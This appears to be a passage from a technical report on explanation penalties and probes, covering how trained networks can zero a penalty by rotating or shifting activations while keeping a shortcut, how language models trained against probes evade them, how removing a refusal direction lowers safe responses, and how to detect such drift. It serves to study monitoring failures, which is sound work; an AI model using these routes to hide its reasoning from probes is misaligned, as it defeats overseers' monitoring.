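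Freezing the weights may not be enough. Many networks, including ResNet-18, contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages of past data. These averages can keep changing while the weights stay fixed, so the developer has to freeze them too.

Freezing keeps the reference valid, but it also preserves everything else in layer l, including the encoded shortcut. A probe that could read the shortcut from this layer before the correction can read it equally well afterwards, so it can't show whether the correction worked. All the change happens above layer l.

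The layers above l can also read the shortcut from directions other than v. If v has a cosine of 0.9 with the true change, the part of the change perpendicular to v is 44% as long as the whole. At a cosine of 0.6, it is 80%. The penalty doesn't limit how strongly the model responds to that part. v usually matches the change for an individual picture less closely than it matches the average change, partly because an artefact affects some pictures more than others.

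The ISIC results suggest that this happens. VGG-16's average sensitivity along v fell by 97%, yet its accuracy with the hidden message remained 17 points below its clean accuracy. On CelebA, the sensitivity of another network, EfficientNet-B0, rounded to zero, but heatmaps still attributed 21% of the relevance to the collar, compared with 26% before. Heatmaps are imperfect evidence, but we would expect both results if the upper layers still used the shortcut through directions the penalty does not cover.

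Freezing also limits what the network can learn instead, because the upper layers can only recombine features that the lower layers already compute. Across the four datasets, RR-ClArC reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.9 points on VGG-16, 4.0 on ResNet-18 and 5.5 on EfficientNet-B0. One possible reason for the difference is that VGG-16 has three trainable layers above the split, while the other two have only one and so have less room to adapt.

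Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this limit for a related method that retrains only the last layer on data without the shortcut. Each image pairs a photograph of an object, which determines the label, with a digit that serves as the shortcut. They swapped each half for another and measured how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the total effect before retraining and 81.6% afterwards, compared with 95.6% for a network never trained on the shortcut.

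The lower layers still contained information about the object. At most positions in the feature maps, the activation responded almost entirely to one half of the picture, but the network then averaged over all positions, which mixed the responses to the two halves. When Chew and Wang replaced the averaging with a trainable attention step and kept the layers below it frozen, the object's share rose to 95.2%. The developer's choice of which layers to freeze can therefore matter a great deal. Dreyer and colleagues leave open which layer is best for the direction.

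The guarantee ends when someone trains the lower layers again. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that later training without freezing is possible on clean data, where the shortcut no longer helps to predict the label. If the new data still contain the shortcut, the model may start using it again. Keeping the penalty with the old v doesn't restore the guarantee, because v can stop representing the shortcut as the lower layers change.

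## How a penalty can be satisfied while the model keeps its reasons

If the layers below a penalised direction can change, the penalty can fall to zero while the network's outputs stay exactly the same. An invented network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this.

### A rotation that empties the penalty

The inputs are a signal s and a shortcut c, which are uncorrelated and each have mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data, the label equals s + c. Outside that data, the label depends on s alone, so the developer wants the network to ignore c. The hidden layer computes a = Wx from the inputs x = (s, c), and the output is u·a.

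Suppose ordinary training has produced W = identity and u = (1, 1). The first unit carries s, the second carries c, and the output is s + c. Raising c moves the activation along h = (0, 1), so a developer who fits a concept direction correctly finds h. The penalty is (u·h)² = 1.

Now rotate the activations by 45°, so that the two units carry

(s + c)/√2 and (c − s)/√2

and set u = (√2, 0). The output is √2 · (s + c)/√2 = s + c, the same as before for every input. But u·h is now 0, and so is the penalty.

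Raising c by 1 now moves the activation by (1/√2, 1/√2), which is 45° from h. If the developer refits the direction on the current activations and gets v = (1/√2, 1/√2), then u·v = 1 and the penalty is 1 again. The network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as it did at the start.

The refitted penalty returns to its old value because it is equivalent to a penalty on the input gradient on c, which no internal rearrangement can change. Whenever v is the full displacement that one unit of c causes in the activation, u·v is the slope of the output with respect to c.

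### Why training takes the cheaper route

Let the task loss be the mean squared error on the training labels. The total loss is then the task loss plus λ times the penalty, and we can compare three networks:

| Network | Task loss | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | λ |
| Shortcut dropped: W = identity, u = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the shortcut is the intended solution, but it gives up a feature that predicts the training labels. Dembinsky and colleagues found this trade-off in larger networks too, where gains on data with a randomised shortcut often came with losses on data where the shortcut still worked. The rotation satisfies the penalty without giving up the feature. A larger λ doesn't change this, because it only increases the penalty on the unchanged network.

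If W is frozen, as in RR-ClArC, the network cannot use the rotation, and the penalty reduces its reliance on the shortcut as the developer intended. The best output weight for the second unit is then 1/(1 + λ), so at λ = 9 the network keeps a tenth of that reliance.

Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it could get stuck before it reaches a solution with lower total loss. In this example, there is a path along which the total loss falls steadily. After a rotation by an angle θ, with u adjusted to match, the task loss is still zero and the penalty is 1 − sin 2θ, which falls to 0.5 at 15°, 0.13 at 30° and 0 at 45°.

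Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues prove a general version of the last point in *Neural Mechanics* (2020). Whenever a smooth change of the weights leaves the loss the same, the gradient of that loss is perpendicular to the change. The task loss therefore neither helps nor hinders the rotation, and the penalty alone determines its direction. Ordinary weight decay doesn't hinder it either, because a rotation preserves the sum of squared weights, as *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) notes for deep linear networks. In the example, that sum is 4 before and after the rotation.

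Gradient descent does not follow the exact rotation, though. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers only the second unit's output weight, because the task loss starts at its minimum and the penalty depends only on u. This removes part of the shortcut, as intended, but also creates a prediction error. The gradient of the task loss then reduces this error partly by feeding c into the first unit, which the penalty does not cover. The output's weight on the shortcut falls from 1 to 0.73 in three steps, then rises to 0.93 by step twenty, when the penalty is only 0.02.

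Training cannot stop at the intended solution, W = identity and u = (1, 0), because adding a little of c to the first unit still lowers the task loss. The total loss has zero gradient only where the output is exactly s + c and the penalty is zero, apart from some unstable points where both output weights are zero. So if training converges to a stable solution, it fully restores the shortcut for any positive λ.

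After twenty steps, a probe on the network's second unit would still detect the shortcut as well as before, because that unit still carries almost pure c. The direction in which c moves the activation has turned by only 28°, but about four fifths of the shortcut's effect on the output now passes through the first unit. The fact that an old probe still works is therefore weak evidence that a penalty on the same direction still works.

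The argument holds only if the shortcut still helps to predict the training labels, because otherwise giving it up causes no error. The lower layer must also learn fast enough to rebuild the shortcut before training ends. With a much smaller learning rate for W, the network could stay close to the intended solution for a long time.

### How much freedom real networks have

The weights in the example can change unusually freely without changing the network's function because both layers are linear. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's function the same. With a ReLU between two layers, the known changes are swapping units and multiplying one unit's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. In two-layer ReLU networks, these are the only changes that preserve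 the function exactly, apart from some degenerate cases. Gradient descent cannot swap units in small steps without changing the function along the way, so these networks generally cannot rotate their representations and keep exactly the same function.

Rescaling alone can weaken a penalty, however. In the example, doubling the second unit's activation and halving its output weight keeps the output at s + c and the shortcut's direction unchanged, but cuts (u·h)² from 1 to 1/4. Unlike the rotation, this change raises the sum of squared weights, from 4 to 6.25, so weight decay discourages it.

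*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows how much such changes can matter. Kim rescaled the attention heads of trained transformers in ways that preserved every prediction, then ranked the heads by the size of their weight gradients and removed the lowest-ranked ones. For one sentiment classifier, the rankings before and after rescaling disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned network reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. The experiment shows that a gradient taken inside a network can depend on how the network happens to represent its function, but not that training would find these scalings, since Kim chose them on purpose.

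Transformers also allow rotations. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, rotates this stream and adjusts the weights on either side so that the model's output stays the same. This works with RMSNorm, which divides each activation vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change that size, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. LayerNorm also subtracts the average over all units, which treats one direction differently from the others. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a network with LayerNorm must therefore be rewritten before it allows arbitrary rotations.

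Even without further training, a developer who fits a probe and then compresses the model with such a method has to rotate the probe too. Otherwise, the probe will read the wrong direction, although the model's answers have not changed.

*ARO* (2026) points out that the word embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same rotation. Gradient descent seems unlikely to coordinate this exactly, but a model can evade a penalty without an exact rotation. Only the part of the shortcut that affects the output has to leave the penalised direction, as in the twenty-step run above, and the outputs have to stay similar only on the training data. Zhao and colleagues also describe weight changes that preserve the outputs on particular inputs but not on others, so a network has more possible changes available than the exact symmetries suggest.

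### Shifting every activation

A penalty on a probe's score can fail even more simply. A linear probe computes z = w·a + b and flags an example when z is above zero. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trains language models on the loss

max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that examples with the unwanted property score +2 and the others score −2. The loss is 3 for the first group and 0 for the second. If training lowers every score by 3, the groups move to −1 and −5. The loss is now zero for both, but the gap between them is still 4, and a new probe would separate them as easily as the old one did.

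The network can produce this shift by adding a constant vector k to every activation, with w·k = −3. If the next layer computes Ma + d, it can absorb the change by replacing its offset d with d − Mk:

M(a + k) + (d − Mk) = Ma + d

The shift in each unit can also be tiny. If w has length 1, the shortest suitable k has length 3. When k is spread evenly over a layer of 4,096 units, it changes each one by less than 0.05.

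Gradient descent moves the network towards the shift from the start. The loss on each flagged example falls fastest when the activation moves along −w, so all these examples push the layer's offset the same way and their effects add up. Changing the offset isn't enough to lower the scores of the flagged examples alone, because the network would have to treat them differently from the others. Doing so would not reduce the probe loss any further than the shift does. The loss would also be zero if the flagged group moved to −1 while the other group stayed at −2.

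Normalisation such as RMSNorm makes the compensation only approximate. RMSNorm turns the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, (0.85, 1.13). If the second unit drops by 3 before RMSNorm, the activations become (3, 1) and (6, 5), which RMSNorm turns into (1.34, 0.45) and (1.09, 0.91). No single correction afterwards can return both to (0.85, 1.13). The error is small if the shift is small compared with the activations, and later layers can adapt to some of it. A uniform shift just before batch normalisation needs no compensation, because batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over the batch.

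Language models trained against fixed probes do show such shifts, and refitted probes show rotations as well.

### Moving the computation out of sight

A model can also satisfy the penalty while using the unwanted evidence in a part of the network that the explanation does not cover. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested for this in text classifiers.

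The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained transformer to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each training sentence came with a human rationale, the set of words that justify the label. The explanation loss compared the model's attention in the top layer with this rationale. The researchers trained 15 models per method, each from a different random seed.

Top-layer attention can mislead. Suppose a sentence has two words, m and n, and the rationale marks only m. In the lower layer, the position of m takes half of its information from m and half from n. In the top layer, the classifier attends only to the position of m. The top-layer attention then agrees perfectly with the rationale, but half of what the classifier receives comes from n. Attention rollout, a method that multiplies the attention weights through all the layers, gives each word half of the credit.

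Ferreira and colleagues measured whether each trained model's explanations agreed with the rationales, including explanations not used in training. ALTI and DecompX trace each word's contribution through the whole model. The agreement scores in the table are the percentage chance that a marked word receives a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so random attributions would score 50. The last column gives the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, on test sentences from the same source.

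| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 |
| Attention forced to comply | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout forced to comply | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |

The penalty on attention more than doubled the attention's agreement but left DecompX's unchanged. In a layer-by-layer comparison, only the top layer changed clearly. ALTI's agreement rose by 5.5 points, which Ferreira and colleagues consider small. Part of that rise may come from the top layer's attention, which ALTI includes, but rollout also includes it and did not change.

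The results also fit the argument that a network satisfies a penalty when doing so interferes little with classification, and otherwise leaves it mostly unsatisfied. When Ferreira and colleagues trained on the explanation loss alone, agreement reached 89.0 for attention and 89.4 for rollout, so the network could satisfy either penalty. When they added the classification loss, agreement still reached 78.6 for attention but only 28.7 for rollout.

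In the last two rows of the table, training had to keep the explanation loss close to the lowest value it could reach. Applying this constraint to attention still left DecompX unchanged. Applying it to rollout raised agreement for every method, including those not used in training, but F1 fell by about three points, and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on four sets of reviews from other sources.

An explanation method that covers the whole model does not guarantee such a broad effect. Ferreira and colleagues also used input × gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient. Forcing these explanations to comply raised their agreement from 50.7 to 81.5, but DecompX's agreement rose only to 61.3. Training was unstable, and only about one run in three reached both a low classification loss and a low explanation loss.

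With the attention penalty, average F1 on the four other sources rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points, and the attention maps looked far more human. A developer who saw only these results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Much of the gain came because fewer runs generalised badly, and the models that did come to rely more on the marked words generalised worse. Among the trained models, agreement with the rationales did not predict performance on other sources.

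*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), a later paper, also found that an attention penalty had mixed effects on performance. The penalty improved the three-run average in 6 to 8 of 14 tasks for each of four models. That is 27 of 56 cases in total, about what we would expect if the penalty made no systematic difference.

Ferreira and colleagues used only one pretrained model and one kind of task. Their conclusion also depends on the other attribution methods being right. They checked this by keeping or removing the words with the highest attributions and measuring how the prediction changed. They report this check only for the ordinary models, not the penalised ones, and ALTI and DecompX did best. The unmarked words were not a planted shortcut, so some of them may be useful evidence that the rationales left out. This could explain part of the loss in F1 when the models had to rely on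 the marked words.

### Drift or a narrow explanation

The rotation and the shift are both drift. The direction h and the probe were correct at the start, but training then changed the layer they were fitted to.

The evidence from Ferreira and colleagues mostly concerns a narrow explanation. Training recomputed the attention weights from the current network at every step, so the penalty never used an outdated measurement. Top-layer attention was also a doubtful guide from the start. In the ordinary models it scored 35.6, worse than random attributions, while DecompX scored 58.5.

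Some drift may also have occurred. If the penalty led the lower layers to copy information from unmarked words into the positions of marked ones, those positions would represent something different after training. Researchers could test this by fitting probes for the unmarked words at the marked positions before and after training. Ferreira and colleagues did not run that test, and the small changes they saw below the top layer give little sign of such copying.

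Refitting cannot repair an attention penalty, because the penalty already uses the current weights. The developer would need an explanation that covers more of the network.

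## Measuring how far the representations have moved

To check whether a concept direction or probe has become stale, a developer can run the same inputs through the network before and after training and compare the activations at one layer. The most common score for this comparison is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. CKA is poorly suited to detecting staleness, because it can stay at exactly 1 after a change that makes a penalty useless and fall almost to 0 after a change that leaves a probe working.

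### How CKA works

Let X be the table of activations before training, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y be the same table after training. Subtract each column's average from that column. Linear CKA, the usual form, is then

‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between one new unit and one old unit, so the numerator is large when the new units rise and fall together with the old ones. The two factors in the denominator measure the covariances within each table, and dividing by them keeps the score between 0 and 1.

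CKA also equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when each is written out as one long vector. XXᵀ contains the dot product between the activations of every pair of inputs, so the score is high if inputs that had similar activations before training still have similar activations afterwards.

This second reading shows which changes CKA ignores. If training rotates the activations, then Y = XR with RRᵀ = I, and

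YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

so CKA is 1. If training multiplies all activations by a number a, the numerator and the denominator both grow by a factor of a². If it adds the same vector to every activation, subtracting the column averages removes that vector again.

These properties suited the original purpose. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues wanted to match the layers of one network to those of another trained from different random weights. The units of two such networks have no common order, and with the usual random starting weights, a rotated version of a representation is as likely to arise as the original. A score that changed under rotation would therefore make almost any two networks look different.

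Kornblith and colleagues argued against similarity scores that stay the same under every invertible linear transformation of the activations. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a score is the same for practically any two sets of activations. With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, for example, an invertible linear map can turn almost any table of activations into almost any other.

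Others have since used CKA on networks that change over time. *POUR* (2025), a method for making a trained network forget selected knowledge, lists CKA's invariance to rotation and scaling as a reason to trust the score. Whether this invariance is desirable depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, says that a measure should ignore exactly those changes after which two representations still count as equivalent. When the comparison concerns a fixed direction v, a rotated representation is not equivalent to the old one, because v keeps its old coordinates.

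### A perfect score for a useless penalty

The two-unit network from the previous section, which computes s + c from a signal s and a shortcut c, makes the problem concrete. Its inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and its first layer starts as the identity. The covariances between new and old units are then simply the entries of the new weight matrix W, and those among the new units are the entries of WWᵀ. CKA becomes

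‖W‖²_F / (√2 ‖WWᵀ‖_F)

For the 45° rotation, ‖W‖²_F is 2 and ‖WWᵀ‖_F is √2, so CKA is exactly 1 although the penalty no longer has any effect.

The matrix W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], by contrast, makes the first unit carry s + c and leaves c in the second. ‖W‖²_F is 3 and ‖WWᵀ‖_F is √7, so CKA is 3/√14, or about 0.80. With output weights (1, 0), the network still computes s + c and the penalty on the second unit is zero. The penalty is as useless as it was after the rotation, but this time CKA falls, because mixing the units changes the distances between the inputs' representations.

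| Network | Shortcut's weight in the output | Penalty | CKA with the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut dropped, as intended | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rotated | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| After twenty steps of gradient descent | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The first two rows are the outcome the developer wanted and the one the developer feared, and CKA cannot tell them apart.

The uniform shift from the previous section, which stopped the probe from flagging anything, also leaves CKA at exactly 1. Rotations and shifts are the two changes that most directly invalidate a fixed direction or probe, and CKA is invariant to both by design.

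### Low scores for harmless changes

CKA can also fall sharply after an unimportant change. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a network's activations for 10,000 training pictures from ten classes and moved all the activations of one class further from the rest, in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and edited activations quickly dropped to about 0, yet a single linear classifier still sorted more than 90% of each set correctly.

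Moving a single picture had the same effect, though it had to move much further. One extreme input can outweigh all the others because its dot product with itself grows with the square of its distance from the centre. If two uncorrelated units each have variance 1 across 10,000 inputs, moving one input from the centre by a distance d along the first unit raises that unit's variance to about 1 + d²/10,000. CKA between the activations before and after the move is then 0.63 for d = 100 and 0.01 for d = 1,000, even though the activations for the other 9,999 inputs are unchanged.

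Training can produce such changes too. Davari and colleagues trained a network to change the CKA scores between its layers while preserving its outputs. They could raise or lower all of these scores, and accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point, from 85.9% to 85.4%. In the network with raised scores, part of one class had moved away from the other classes, much as in their manual edit. They made these changes deliberately and say that many applications may never encounter them. Still, a low CKA score is only a reason to look more closely at the activations.

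Some newer measures do better on this test. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes one that stays at about 0.78 under changes that keep the classes separable, while CKA keeps falling as the changes get larger.

### Concepts with little variance

A more worrying problem for explanation penalties is that CKA mainly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. If one unit has variance 100 and another, which carries the shortcut, has variance 1, deleting the second unit lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995.

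Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in a real network. They argue that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity). To test sensitivity, they took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components (its directions of variation, ranked by size), starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detected once the measure's value exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random weights.

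| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy of a sentiment probe by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing had gone before CKA reached the threshold.

The last measure in the table looks best here but fails the specificity test. It shows a bigger difference between layer 7 in two separately trained BERT models than between layer 7 and any other layer within one model. The Procrustes distance, which we explain below, was the most reliable compromise across a larger set of tests. No measure did significantly better than chance in one of these tests, which concerned accuracy on unusual data.

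Two checkpoints of the same network normally differ much less than two networks trained from scratch, so a developer comparing checkpoints can use a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold helps only if the change in the score is larger than its sampling error, and a change of 0.00005 would be hard to detect.

### Too few inputs

CKA is also too high when the number of inputs is small compared with the number of units. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for tables of unrelated random numbers. If both tables have N rows and P columns, it simplifies to

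CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 4,096 units, this is 0.89 for 500 inputs and 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations usually vary in far fewer directions than there are units, so the problem should be smaller in practice, but it always makes a network that has changed look as if it had not.

The inflation comes from the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which compare each input with itself. These entries are large in both matrices even if the tables X and Y are unrelated. A corrected estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues added to a later version of their paper, leaves them out and can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The corrected score stayed near zero throughout, while the ordinary one approached 1.

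They also recommend checking the score by shuffling the rows of one table, so that the inputs no longer match, and computing it again. When they compared image networks with magnetic recordings of human brain activity, ordinary CKA was no higher for the correct order than for a shuffled one. A developer who sees a CKA of 0.9 between two checkpoints should know the shuffled score before concluding that little has changed.

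*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that 10,000 pictures were enough for linear CKA between image models to be stable. If the full tables do not fit in memory, a developer can average the terms of the formula over small batches, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) proposes.

Even the corrected score keeps a little bias, because it is a ratio of estimates. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They study a related quantity that does have one, the centred kernel distance, which measures the size of the difference between the centred versions of XXᵀ and YYᵀ instead of the cosine between them. The error of their estimate shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are.

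This distance is not normalised, so it also changes when the activations are uniformly rescaled, which matters for a penalty whose size depends on their scale. But it is still zero after a rotation, which leaves XXᵀ unchanged, or a shift, which centring removes. The usual error bars, computed by resampling the data, are also unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it would be if a layer had not moved. Xiong and colleagues recommend other tests for that case. They do not claim that their distance is better than CKA in general.

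### Following one direction or probe

All of these scores summarise a whole layer, but a penalty targets one direction or one probe. A developer with labelled examples can measure directly what has happened to that direction or probe.

The angle between the old vector and one refitted on the current activations is the natural measure of how far a direction has moved. This angle is 45° in both the rotated and the mixed network, and 28° after the twenty training steps. If the cosine of the angle is ρ, a sensitivity penalty misses a share √(1 − ρ²) of the concept's effect, as it does with a badly fitted direction.

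Refitting gives a different vector every time, even when the model has not changed, which makes drift hard to measure. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) measured this variation in language models by fitting a direction on each half of their training examples. The cosine between the halves was 0.78 to 0.97 for directions that compare the average activations of the two classes. For directions that also correct partly for correlations between units, as linear classifiers tend to do, it was below 0.2, which is an angle of about 80° or more without any drift.

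The halves contained only 54 to 150 examples, so more data should reduce the noise. The developer can also correct for it by dividing the cosine between the old and new directions by the cosine between two fits on the same model. For example, if the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.6, and two fits on the same model have a cosine of 0.9 for both models, the corrected value is 0.67.

The developer can apply the old probe to the new activations and record its accuracy and its average score for each group. After the uniform shift, accuracy drops from 100% to 50% if the groups are of equal size, but the gap between the average scores is unchanged, so moving the threshold would repair the probe completely. If the gap had closed as well, a new threshold would not help, and the developer would need to refit the probe to find out whether the activations still contain the information.

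An old probe can still work well when there is a large angle between it and a newly trained one. Alpman and Altun moved probes from one language model to another, and on a task about mathematics problems the transferred probe had a cosine of only about 0.13 with one trained on the new model, but kept about 95% of that probe's advantage over guessing. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different vectors can separate the same two groups. A sensitivity penalty would work much less well with such a vector, because at a cosine of 0.13 it would leave about 99% of the concept's effect unpenalized.

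The reverse also happens. In the twenty-step run, the old probe kept working longer than the penalty on the same direction. The developer should therefore measure the angle if the penalty is on sensitivity, and the old probe's scores if the penalty is on those scores.

If the property is the model's own behaviour, the labels can go out of date too. One of Alpman and Altun's probes predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, and it transferred worse than the others. Part of the loss arose because the two models changed their answers on different prompts. After further training, a model's behaviour may likewise no longer match the old labels, so the developer has to relabel the examples before attributing errors to the probe.

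### Telling a rotation from a loss

A developer without fresh labels can still find out what kind of change has taken place, by checking how much of the difference between X and Y simple maps can undo. The orthogonal Procrustes distance uses the best rotation:

min ‖XR − Y‖²_F over all R with RᵀR = I

The minimum equals ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*, where the last norm is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. A more flexible version fits the new activations to the old ones with an affine map, which can also stretch, mix and shift them.

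The next table gives the average squared difference per input in the two-unit network, whose activations have a total variance of 2.

| Change | No correction | After the best rotation | After the best affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45° | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixing | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Second unit deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The raw difference is about the same for each change, but the corrections show that only the last change destroyed information. To detect this loss, the affine map has to run from the new activations to the old ones. A map in the opposite direction could predict the new activations perfectly even after the deletion, because everything that remains was already in the old ones.

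An affine map also has to be tested on inputs that were not used to fit it, because when there are more units than inputs, the map can match almost any two tables exactly. Kornblith and colleagues rejected scores that ignore all linear changes for the same reason.

Continued training in real networks involves more than rotation, so Alpman and Altun tested whether a more flexible map is always better. They fitted maps between 30 pairs drawn from six language models, using 600 neutral sentences for each pair. They then sent probes through the maps and measured how often a probe ranked an example with the probed property above one without it.

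Probes transferred best through rotations, with a median of 0.88. A map that first evened out the variance in all directions matched the neutral sentences more closely than rotations did, with an average cosine of 0.68 compared with 0.60, but its probes reached only 0.85. Four even more flexible maps also fitted the sentences better than rotations but transferred the probes less well. The pattern held with 20,000 sentences.

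This happens for much the same reason that CKA misses low-variance directions. With 20,000 sentences, the top quarter of directions contained 97.3% of the variance, so a map can fit well while shrinking everything else. But for two of the tasks, about 20% and 40% of the probe's weight lay in the other three quarters. One of the flexible maps compressed the lowest quarter seven times as strongly as the highest. A rotation cannot do this because it preserves all lengths and angles.

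These results concern separately trained models, and two checkpoints of one model should be easier to align. But even for checkpoints, a small alignment error on general text is probably weak evidence that a concept is well aligned if that concept contributes little to the variance. This is because the problem depends on how variance is distributed, not on why the models differ. Using unlabelled inputs from the probe's own subject area slightly raised the median, from 0.88 to 0.90.

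### Old features, new inputs

A developer can use a sparse autoencoder to check thousands of directions at once. This is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few for each input. The developer can keep the autoencoder fixed and measure how much worse it rebuilds the activations after the model changes.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, did this with six base language models and the chat models trained from them. Each dictionary had 65,536 features and used 100 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The unexplained share of the variance rose by about 5% when they switched from ordinary text to chat conversations, and by only another 2 to 3% when they switched from the base model to the chat model. Chat training had hardly changed the representations, judged by reconstruction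 error.

The set of active features had changed far more. The base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, only about 18 to 67 of the base model's active features were also active in the chat model.

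They then studied how a small chat model, Gemma 2 2B, refuses harmful requests. They picked the 64 features that reacted most strongly to harmful prompts in the chat model, did the same for the base model, and found only five features in both lists. They combined each list into a single direction and removed that direction from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% when the direction came from the chat model's features, but only to about 70% when it came from the base model's.

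Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly reuses existing concepts and changes when they become active. The low reconstruction error is evidence only that the old directions can still rebuild the new activations. Whether a feature keeps its meaning when it starts to react to harmful requests depends partly on how we define meaning. Either way, a penalty on the features that tracked harmful prompts in the base model would have missed most of those that mattered after chat training, and the reconstruction error would have given a developer almost no warning.

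### Individual concepts during training

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracks single concepts across checkpoints. For each concept, it collects activations of examples that show the concept and computes their average direction, the range of their lengths, and the largest deviation from the average direction, measured as cosine distance (1 minus the cosine).

The amount of drift depended strongly on the kind of training. Training CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, from scratch turned the average directions substantially at every depth examined. Reinforcement learning on questions about pictures changed the model Qwen2-VL almost only in its last layer, where the average direction moved by a cosine distance of about 0.026, or 13°. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems left most concepts in a small language model nearly unchanged, but a few became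 more tightly clustered at particular layers. For example, the largest deviation for the concept "minute" in the last layer tracked shrank from 0.711 to 0.594.

A small change in the average direction of a concept's examples does not show that a direction fitted before reinforcement learning is still safe to use in most layers. The average is a crude measure because it includes everything those examples share with all other inputs. Suppose every activation contains a common part (10, 0) and the concept adds (0, 1). If training reverses the concept, so that it now adds (0, −1), the average direction moves from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine distance between the two averages is only 0.02, less than the change in Qwen2-VL's last layer, although the concept direction has turned by 180°.

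Tang and colleagues' checks suggest that this problem occurs with images. In Qwen2-VL, the region they fitted to a visual concept contained almost as large a share of the unrelated examples as of those showing the concept. Subtracting the average activation of examples without the concept would give a more useful measure of drift. None of the three training runs included an explanation penalty, which would push the network to move one particular concept.

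### Which measure detects which change

Three measurements together cover all the changes discussed here: the angle between the old and refitted directions, the old probe's average scores for examples with and without the concept, and the accuracy of a new probe. All three need labelled examples of both kinds, which the developer should set aside before training starts. The other measures need no labels and can give a rough warning between these checks.

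In the table, mixing means that units start to carry blends of what they carried before, and loss means that no linear probe can recover the concept any more. The entries for the first four measures assume centred activations. The entries for measures tied to a direction or probe refer only to changes that affect that direction or probe.

| Measure | Rotation | Shift | Uniform rescaling | Mixing | Loss of the concept |
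|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | No | No | No | Yes | Only if it had high variance |
| Centred kernel distance | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it had high variance |
| Error after the best rotation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it had high variance |
| Error after the best affine map from new to old | No | No | No | No | Only if it had high variance |
| Angle between old and refitted direction | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, but it looks like a rotation |
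| Old probe's accuracy | Usually | If scores cross the threshold | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Old probe's average score for each group | Usually | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| New probe's accuracy | No | No | No | No | Yes |
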